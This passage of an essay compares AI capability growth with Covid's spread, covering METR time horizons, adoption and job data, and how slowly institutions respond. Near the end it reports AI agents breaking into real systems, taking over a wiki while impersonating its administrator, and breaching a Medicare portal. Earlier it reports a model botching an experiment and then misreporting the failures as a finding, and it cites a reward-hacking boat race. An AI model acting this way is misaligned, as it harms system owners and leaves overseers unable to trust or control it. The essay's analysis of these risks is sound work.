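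The paper calls continued exponential growth plausible and argues only that a plateau should be taken equally seriously. It does not present either curve as a firm forecast. The version listed for ICML, a machine-learning conference, makes a bolder claim in its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and the evidence so far is against that claim.

The paper's curves failed, but one of its ideas still stands. A product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time if a new one starts before the old ones flatten. If AI progress works this way, growth will continue only as long as researchers keep finding advances as large as reasoning, and we can't tell from past time horizons whether they will. The statistical reanalysis of METR's enlarged task set reached a similar conclusion without making the paper's prediction. Four reasonable models fitted the data about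 equally well but gave widely different forecasts.

### Schrittwieser's dates

In a September 2025 blog post, Julian Schrittwieser accused commentators of repeating the mistakes of early 2020. He predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, and that models would often outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

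On METR's usual measure, the first prediction came true about four months early, when Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026. The prediction was bolder than the old seven-month trend, which would not have reached eight hours until late August 2026, starting from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025. But "work autonomously for full days" suggests an agent that people can trust to do a day's work unsupervised, and they can't trust a model that fails half the time to do that. At 80% reliability, Opus 4.6's horizon was little more than an hour.

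The second forecast comes due in less than a month, and it may never be clear whether it came true. METR tests mostly software work, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model can therefore match experts on many well-defined tasks in many industries and still fail at ordinary parts of the same people's jobs. In that case, Schrittwieser would be right if the forecast is about well-defined tasks but wrong if it is about whole jobs. The date for his third forecast is still a year away.

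Even people who took the trend seriously tended to guess low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes the forecast she made in January 2026, shortly before the horizon jumped. The long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March she thought that forecast was much too conservative. If a working week means 40 hours, the November figure is at the upper edge of her range, though it comes from a newer set of tasks.

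### Alexander's rule for trends nobody understands

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks the Wharton paper first in a mock hall of fame for people who saw an S-curve too soon. The other entries are United Nations demographers who kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters who predicted every year that the growth of solar power would level off. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, and gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stuck at about 3,500 km/h. He objects to people treating this truism as a reason to think the end is near.

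He would rather forecast from an understanding of the process, as one can with an epidemic. He thinks people understand some parts of AI progress, such as the cost of data centres, but not others, such as why larger models keep getting better. He argues that anyone who rejects the detailed forecasts should fall back on Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old.

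The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. Let u be the fraction of that life already over, so that u can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The whole life is then 7/u years, which is longer than t years whenever u is below 7/t. The chance of surviving to year t is therefore 7/t. For two more years, t is 9, and the chance that the trend ends first is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%. It has an even chance of lasting to year 14, another seven years. (Strictly, seven more years is the median. The average under this formula is infinite.)

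The result depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks took over image recognition | 14 years | 12.5% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% |
| 2023, near the start of the faster growth | 3 years | 40% |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% |

The forecast also depends on what counts as an end to the trend. If the trend is a fixed doubling time of seven months, it ended around 2024, when growth sped up. Lindy's Law gives the chance of a change but not its direction, so a 22% chance that the trend breaks covers both faster growth and a plateau.

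The present is also not a random moment, because people start asking whether a trend will end when they notice something running short, such as data or money. By then the end may be closer than the formula assumes. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what his assumed distribution would mean for AI. In late February 2020, the known outbreak was two months old, and the formula would have given its growth an even chance of stopping within two more months. Epidemiologists ignored this kind of reasoning because they knew why cases were growing and what would stop the growth.

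His rule is still a good answer to someone whose only argument is that all exponentials flatten. The 22% chance that the trend ends within two years is substantial, but that leaves a 78% chance that it continues. With a doubling time of four months, two more years would bring six doublings and tasks 64 times as long, and a 78% chance of that is enough to justify a warning.

### Fewer extra chips, more AI researchers

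Growth in one input to AI progress has already slowed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, doubling in under five months.

Time horizons grew faster over the same years. Epoch AI separately tested four measures of capability and found that three had sped up compared with a single trend from 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

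*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January revision, predicted that this boost would run out in 2026 or 2027. For example, if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's computing power, the company can multiply that share by ten, and then nearly by ten again, without buying any chips. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total. The 3.6-month doubling time in November shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

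By October 2026, AI may have been contributing to its own progress. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, summarizes the main findings. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing research probably caused most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

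Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted Anthropic's public scores and thought they fitted a single jump with the Mythos model followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, which is still an acceleration, but a smaller one.

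OpenAI's data has a similar kink around March 2026 in the progress of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the jump was a one-time catch-up, and a forecaster who took it for a new growth rate would overestimate future progress.

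If AI speeds up AI research, growth is faster than exponential, because the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose the time horizon doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After two years, tasks are about 415 times as long, compared with 64 times if the doubling time is fixed. If each doubling instead takes 10% more time because good ideas get harder to find, tasks are about 30 times as long. Present data can't distinguish these cases, since 10% of four months is only twelve days. The accelerating case also implies infinitely many doublings within forty months, so growth would have to depart from the formula before then.

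This feedback is the part of AI progress most like infection, because progress would cause more progress. It is also the evidence least visible to the public, because AI companies own the best data on it. Epidemiologists in 2020 also had poor data on how fast the virus spread, but the best of that data didn't belong to a company.

### When alarm speeds things up

Alarm slowed the epidemic in 2020 because people stayed at home. Alarm about AI can instead speed up progress, because a steep curve also attracts investors. Nguyen and Fithian presume that METR's chart convinced many people that AI was advancing and that investing in it would bring returns. That investment buys chips, which help to sustain the trend. Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same argument to warn of superintelligence in an essay and then to raise billions to invest in the companies that would supply it.

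A forecast of exponential growth in AI can therefore help make itself true for a while, whereas a forecast of exponential infection helped make itself false if people believed it. That would make extrapolation safer for AI than it was for Covid, at least until investors lose confidence. Lower expectations would then cut spending on chips, which would slow progress and lower expectations further.

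Alarm can also slow AI progress if it leads to restraint. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart helped build support for a slowdown before the idea reached the front pages in the summer of 2026, with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders among its advocates.

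## How quickly capability changes work and daily life

Even if AI capability keeps doubling every few months, most people will notice only when it changes their jobs, bills or safety. A virus spreads without anyone's consent, but a hospital has to buy an AI system, fit it into the work, trust its answers and get permission to use it before the system has any effect there. Whether AI's effects can spread faster than people can respond depends largely on how long those steps take.

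### From a passed test to a changed job

A model can do well on tests and still be too unreliable for a job. Epoch AI checked this by giving leading models some of its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. In October 2026 the best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or returned their work on every task if a person had submitted it (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then treated those failures as a key finding about the models.

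Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models the following month. None met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so employers can't infer from a high benchmark score that a model is ready to do a job unaided.

Still, Epoch had already dropped one task from its test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. So a model's score on a task can rise for a long time with little effect on who does the work, until a small further improvement lets people hand the task to the model. Nobody knows how many tasks are close to that point, but if many are, today's small effects are a poor guide to next year's.

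An employer can also gain from a model that often fails, provided that checking its work takes little time. Suppose a job takes a person T hours and the model gets it right with probability p. A person takes c hours to check the result and redoes the job if it is wrong, so the average time is c + (1 − p)T. For a ten-hour job and a model that is right half the time, the average is six hours if checking takes one hour, but eleven if checking takes six. AI saves time only when c/T is less than p. Programmers can often check code by running it, which helps explain why AI changed their work first. A lawyer who has to reread every cited case gains much less until she trusts the model enough to stop rereading them.

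Integration means connecting the model to a firm's records and old software, and complying with its security rules. Weeks gives the example of Morgan Stanley, which started piloting an AI assistant for its financial advisers in 2021 and finished rolling it out in 2023. The final version ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released only in March 2023, so the bank probably spent part of those two years waiting for a good enough model.

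Someone also has to be accountable for AI's mistakes, and in some fields a regulator has to approve its use. Weeks relays estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, for how soon AI will change different kinds of work. The estimates are one to two years for software engineering, customer service and digital marketing; three to five for finance, law and consulting, because firms there need regulatory approval and have to settle who is liable; and five to ten or more for health care and education. These are second-hand forecasts, and I would not rely on the exact numbers, but the order is plausible.

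A delay that is the same for everyone gives people more time to prepare but doesn't make the change more gradual. If every law firm took exactly two years to start using a new model, they would all need fewer junior lawyers in the same month, two years after its release. If some firms took one year and others ten, the people who lost work wouldn't all look for new jobs at once.

### How factories switched to electric motors

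Reorganising the work usually takes longest, as it did when factories electrified. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories, and their share reached about half only around 1920.

Owners had built their factories around steam. One large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little except some fuel. The larger gain came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft, and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. This required a new factory, and few owners would scrap an old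 one that still made money. Manufacturing productivity began to rise quickly only in the 1920s.

If adoption follows a logistic curve and rises from 5% to 50% in twenty years, it takes about thirty years to rise from 10% to 90%. AI is spreading faster than that, though how much faster depends on how adoption is measured.

### How many people and firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The share that reported using AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023, when the survey first asked, to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function. Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Bureau data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

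At that pace, the number of businesses using AI doubles about every 21 months. If all businesses eventually use it, the logistic formula gives roughly nine years to go from 10% to 90%, about a third of the time electric motors needed. But the motor figures measure how much of the work electricity did, while a business counts as an AI user if anyone there used it even once in two weeks. The share of health care businesses using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6% over the same eleven months and is ahead of the average, although health care is on the OECD's slow list. That share includes any clinic where a receptionist drafts letters with a chatbot, even if its doctors work exactly as before.

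The wider question also settled an argument from 2025. That September, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data in which AI use by large companies appeared to be falling. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew it a year later. Among companies with at least 250 employees, use had climbed from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. (The Bureau has since had to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, because of an executive order, and this may disturb the series again.)

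Businesses have also become better at predicting their own adoption. According to a government working paper summarised by TechInformed, firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were.

Other studies give much higher figures because they count different things. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census survey of firms with a survey of individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights firms by number of employees. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses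 payment data from Ramp, a corporate card provider.

| What the survey counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Americans who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Firms using AI, according to executives in four countries | Published early 2026 | 69% |
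| Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for an AI product | September 2026 | Over 50% |

Most American businesses are tiny, and the first row gives each business equal weight, so a plumber with two employees counts as much as a bank. Many people also use AI at work even though their employer hasn't adopted it.

Consumers have adopted AI faster. OpenAI reported in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February it had 900 million weekly users, about 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach the same mark.

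Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, a rate equivalent to doubling every five to six months. That is close to the pace at which capability doubles and nearly four times as fast as AI is spreading among businesses. Anthropic may have taken some of those sales from rivals, but much of the growth probably comes from existing customers using AI far more heavily than before. At the third quarter's rate, the company's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, less than 0.1% of the world's output.

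### Trying a tool and depending on it

A firm depends on a tool when taking it away would stop the work. By that standard, most AI use is still shallow. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the executives surveyed used AI regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

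Households show a similar gap. In a June 2025 Census survey, 57% of American adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, but only 4.5% had used it instead of hiring a person, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). That survey is well over a year old, and the 4.5% figure may have risen a good deal since.

Programmers are the clearest case of people who have come to depend on AI, and METR documented this partly by accident. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. According to a passage Willison quotes, METR was surprised to find that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. Sceptics have quoted the 19% figure ever since.

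METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

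AI would have helped most on the missing tasks, so the true speed-up was probably larger than METR measured. The 19% slowdown therefore describes the tools of early 2025 and shouldn't be used as evidence about the present. But the refusals don't show how large the gain is, since people can grow attached to a tool that saves effort but not much time.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5 and asked them all to speed up the same program for training a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times faster than the others. Only the model differed, with no new training for participants or reorganisation of their work. However, the pilot tested only one task, and that task had a measurable answer,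 which is the kind that suits AI best.

### Pay and hiring

The best evidence that heavy use can leave pay untouched comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect, such as software development, marketing and teaching, and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. They then compared how earnings changed for people who took up chatbots and for similar people who didn't. Two years after ChatGPT's launch there was no difference, and the data rule out an average effect above 2%. (An earlier version, which FlowingData (2025) describes, ruled out effects above 1%.)

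Low use doesn't explain this. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained people, 93% of workers used them, and about one in five saved more than an hour on the days they did. Most users (85%) spent the saved time on other tasks, some of them new, such as checking AI output or detecting homework that a chatbot had written. Adopters were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers', but there were too few of them to change the average.

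The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do hours of work alone, so the study doesn't measure the effects of later models. It also follows people who already had jobs. If AI mainly leads companies to hire fewer beginners, the people harmed aren't in the study.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million US employees, up to June 2026, to compare employment across occupations ranked by how many of their tasks AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no such gap. Employers mostly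 hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace a task rather than to help with it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. A Brookings review calls the evidence on AI and jobs inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. In Humlum and Vestergaard's data, early-career jobs have also declined in exposed occupations, but the decline did not come from the firms that adopted AI. The earlier end of their data can't fully explain the disagreement, because the American gap had already reached 15%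 by July 2025.

The first version of the American paper put the gap at 13%, but it used a more complicated model, so comparing that figure with the current 19% overstates the change. On the current measure, the gap grew from zero to 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, and by another four percentage points in the next eleven months. This growth was roughly steady, if anything slowing slightly, while METR's time horizon grew at least sixfold. If AI is causing the gap, its effect is not yet growing as fast as its capability.

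AI has had little visible effect on employment across the whole economy. In the payroll data, total employment rose 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose 4%. Tabarrok reports that when the Census Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total employment, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had decreased it, and the rest saw no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier.

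The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect only slightly larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising by 1.4% and employment falling by 0.7%. Employees expect employment to rise by 0.5%. Either these people know how slowly their firms change, or they are judging by present effects, as step 3 of the comparison predicts.

### Why AI might spread faster than motors did

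A factory owner had to put up a new building to get the full benefit of electricity. A firm that has already connected a language model to its records can usually replace it with a better one in days, because most of the integration work carries over. METR's pilot suggests how much a better model can help. Workers also don't always wait for their employers, and 41% of the Danish workers whose management had taken no steps still used chatbots.

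AI can also do some of the work of integrating AI into workplaces. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, install and test software, and troubleshoot problems shown on a screen. A model that operates a computer the way a clerk does can use old systems that were not designed to exchange data with AI, and those systems are a large part of why integration is slow. In Denmark, 26% of the new tasks that chatbots created were integration work, such as writing usage policies and building chatbots into routines. Later models could do much of that work.

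On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model. That is rapid improvement, but few firms would let a program that fails about a quarter of the time run their payroll, and AI can't accept legal responsibility for a mistake. Software that installs itself greatly shortens integration and somewhat shortens reorganisation, but people still largely decide how long liability and regulation take.

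A delay of a few years looks more likely for office work outside heavily regulated fields than the decades that motors took. That is slower than a pandemic, but legislatures and universities also need years to change course.

### AI research and attacks need little diffusion

The delays are much shorter where the people who build a model also use it, or where the user doesn't care about rules:

| Source of delay | A hospital | An AI company's own research | A criminal hacker |
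|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | One wrong answer can harm a patient | Automatic tests catch many errors | Failures cost little if one attempt works |
| Integration | Decades-old record systems | Staff build models and tools together | A laptop may be enough |
| Liability | The hospital pays for mistakes | Few outsiders rely on an experiment | The hacker ignores it |
| Regulation | Some uses need approval | Few rules apply before release | The hacker is breaking the law already |
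| Reorganisation | New roles, rotas and training | Managers can change a small team in weeks | One person decides |

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace is the best evidence on the middle column. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. When METR included models from other developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

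AI may already have changed one workplace substantially while nine in ten executives elsewhere see no effect. Slow adoption elsewhere does not hold that workplace back, except by limiting the revenue that pays for its chips. Slow adoption also widens the gap between the newest models and those in ordinary use. If firms use two-year-old models and the time horizon doubles every four months, the newest models can handle tasks 64 times as long as the models those firms use can. If faster research cuts the doubling time to two months, the factor is about 4,000.

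The worst risks depend on the most capable model that exists, while most job losses depend on the typical model in use. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which they could do without any hospital or law firm adopting them.

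Attackers can use less reliable tools than businesses can. A hacking tool that works 5% of the time is useless to a company that needs dependable software, but someone who tries it on fifty separate targets has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, according to the model's announcement. A criminal would still have to get past OpenAI's safeguards or find a comparable model without them. Some attacks also require slow physical work, such as growing a dangerous pathogen, even if a model can explain how to do it.

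Defenders can use the same models, but their repairs don't protect anyone until they have been approved and made to work with the hospital's old record systems, as the hospital column of the table shows.

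## Whether warnings come in time and institutions act on them

Slow adoption of AI gives governments time to prepare only if they get a warning and act on it. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna looked at the pandemic and doubted that governments would do so. Her essay supports steps 3 and 4 of the comparison without assuming any growth rate for AI.

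### Krakovna's test case

A slow takeoff is a path to very powerful AI that takes years and passes through visible intermediate stages. Krakovna uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be fast, since doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. At 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

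People who find a slow takeoff reassuring expect institutions to learn from weaker AI systems, notice warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. Krakovna thought Covid had given governments all of these chances. They had already dealt with SARS, but they failed to adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's notice while the outbreak was mostly in China, but most didn't use it to stock protective equipment or build up testing. Well into March, people were still calling the virus "overblown", so anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before there was agreement and risk looking panicky.

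These precautions were cheap, and experts had been predicting a coronavirus outbreak for years. The danger from very capable AI is less tangible and less well understood, so Krakovna took the failure to prepare for the pandemic as a bad sign. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions improved first.

A later comment on the essay adds examples from the following waves. Britain delayed locking down against the Alpha variant because politicians were reluctant to "cancel Christmas", and several countries banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than they had to the original virus. Institutions evidently learn from repeated warnings, at least when the new danger looks like the last one.

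### Shah's replies, and the answers to him

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarised Krakovna's essay in his newsletter and disagreed with much of it. He pointed out that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for the virus, but he expected governments and companies to have several years to make the important decisions about AI. The drawback he saw was that AI might never produce the kind of crisis that makes governments hurry.

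Shah thought prevention was a bigger difference. Nobody can stop new diseases from appearing, so governments mostly have to limit the damage afterwards. With AI, developers can study how weaker systems fail and avoid building or releasing a dangerous one. Krakovna answered that people can also prevent some pandemics by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening security at laboratories. Shah agreed that this lowers the odds, but thought no government could eliminate pandemics with current technology.

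Shah had also argued that Covid brought many new problems, such as a mask shortage in every country at once, whereas the causes of misalignment would change little as AI systems grew more powerful. Other commenters replied that governments had failed at simple problems they already understood. Shah accepted that this weakened his argument about new problems, but not his other two arguments.

How useful an early failure is as a warning depends on what people learn from it. One exchange discussed an AI system trained to score points in a boat-racing game, where the boat went round in circles collecting turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. A developer could conclude only that this scoring rule fails on this level of this game, and Shah agreed that if people learn only that much from each failure, they should expect disaster. But a developer could also conclude that AI systems will pursue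 whatever the designers measure, even when it differs from what the designers wanted. That lesson applies to far more powerful systems, and people could learn it from a game years in advance.

Another commenter thought Covid resembled a sudden takeoff more than a slow one, since the virus was unknown until the end of 2019, whereas in a slow takeoff everyone would see AI doing a large share of the world's work. Krakovna partly agreed. She thought the response during 2020 was a better guide to a takeoff lasting months, while the poor preparation before 2020 was a better guide to a slow one. But she doubted that visible economic effects would make people worry about more powerful systems. She expected that if every home had a robot, some people would say theirs wasn't trying to take over the world, so the fears must be exaggerated.

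Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, was more pessimistic than Krakovna. He expected AI risk to become a party-political issue, and thought a dangerous AI system would easily find human "allies" who would help block an effective response. He argued that "more competent institutions" would therefore have to include large reforms of democratic politics, which somebody would already have made if they were easy. Even without an AI system recruiting supporters, millions of workers, shareholders and customers have reason to oppose restrictions because they gain from AI, whereas very few people made money when the virus spread.

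Shah was not especially confident in institutions. He was willing to defend putting the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80%, and probably below 50%, because people could agree not to build powerful AI if aligning it turned out to be impossible. He mainly argued that a slow takeoff would differ too much from Covid for anyone to assume institutions would fail in the same way.

### Two months, counted in doublings

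Shah's estimate of two months is about right, though the exact figure depends on when the count starts. Britain locked down 53 days after WHO declared an emergency, and 83 days after the first notice from Wuhan. Some countries took particular measures sooner. In his talk on AI's March 2020, Patel credited South Korea with an early commitment to buy tests, which the United States did not make.

Sixty days is 20 doublings if infections double every three days, which multiplies them by about a million. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, 60 days is only half a doubling, and the growth is a factor of about 1.4:

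| Delay before acting | Infections, doubling every 3 days | AI time horizon, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | About 1,000,000 times as many | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 year | The epidemic runs out of people in about 100 days | 8 times as long |
| 3 years | | 512 times as long |

A government would have to delay for 80 months, or nearly seven years, before the AI time horizon doubled 20 times. By this measure, a government that performed as it did in 2020 would handle AI quite well.

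In 2020, governments took two months to issue emergency orders under existing laws. Ministers could close schools because earlier parliaments had given them the power. Few governments have comparable powers over AI, so most would first have to pass a law, set up an agency and hire people who understand the technology. If this takes three years, AI's time horizon would grow 512-fold in the meantime at a four-month doubling time, or about a thousandfold at the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026.

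The count may also have started some time ago. The first usable warning may have been the statement on extinction risk that hundreds of researchers and executives signed in May 2023, when the leading model, GPT-4, had a time horizon of about four minutes. By November 2026, the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The newer figure comes from a different set of tasks, but if the two are comparable, the time horizon grew 600-fold, or just over nine doublings. By that count, governments have already gone through almost half as many doublings as the 20 that passed in early 2020.

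Multiplying also assumes that harm grows in step with capability. Deaths from Covid rose roughly in proportion to infections, so each doubling made things about twice as bad. Some harms from AI may instead have a threshold, with no damage until a system can complete every part of a difficult project. Suppose a serious attack takes 500 hours of skilled work, or about three months. That is 3.6 doublings from a horizon of 40 hours, which would take about 15 months. A law would arrive in time if it took one year but not if it took three. If the attack takes only 50 hours, the threshold is less than six weeks away, and even a response as quick as the one in 2020 would be late. Nobody knows where such thresholds are, so a growth factor of 1.4 is reassuring only for harms that build up gradually.

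### What people can see of AI

In early March 2020, US surveillance was detecting about one infection in a hundred. AI capability is much easier to observe. Anyone can test a released model on the day it comes out, groups such as METR and Epoch AI publish results for most leading models, and economists can follow hiring in occupations exposed to AI month by month.

Most people still don't see the newest models. Free users judge AI by weaker versions, and AI companies use some models internally before outsiders can try them. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported one such system. Model 2 did considerably better than Anthropic's released models on measures of how far AI could replace the company's own researchers, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Outsiders learned this because Anthropic disclosed it, and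 much of the disclosure was voluntary.

An audience member at Patel's talk pointed out that companies may also prefer to release AI in small steps so that no single release provokes a reaction. The spread of a virus involves no such strategy. But gradual releases also give people more chances to see what is coming.

Accidents are harder to detect than capabilities. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three separate incidents during security tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff came across a batch that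 the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, asked Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

OpenAI's agents caused accidents too. Moody (2026) describes how they took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. On 26 May some of the agents began posting under the administrator's name with one Latin letter replaced by a near-identical Cyrillic one. The public heard about the takeover in early September, but OpenAI seems to have known for months. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects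 minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Delay in doublings, at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | September | About 2 |
| OpenAI agents take over a wiki | By late May | Early September | About 1 |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | June | September | Just under 1 |

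In Europe in 2020, infections doubled three times in the nine days between a person's infection and a confirmed case. Measured in doublings, AI accidents are reported somewhat sooner than cases were. But the delay in 2020 came largely from incubation and laboratory work, whereas AI accidents were reported late because companies had not looked in the right place or had not told anyone. Nobody can estimate how many incidents remain unknown, because no outside body tests a random sample of AI agents the way a health service can test a random sample of people.

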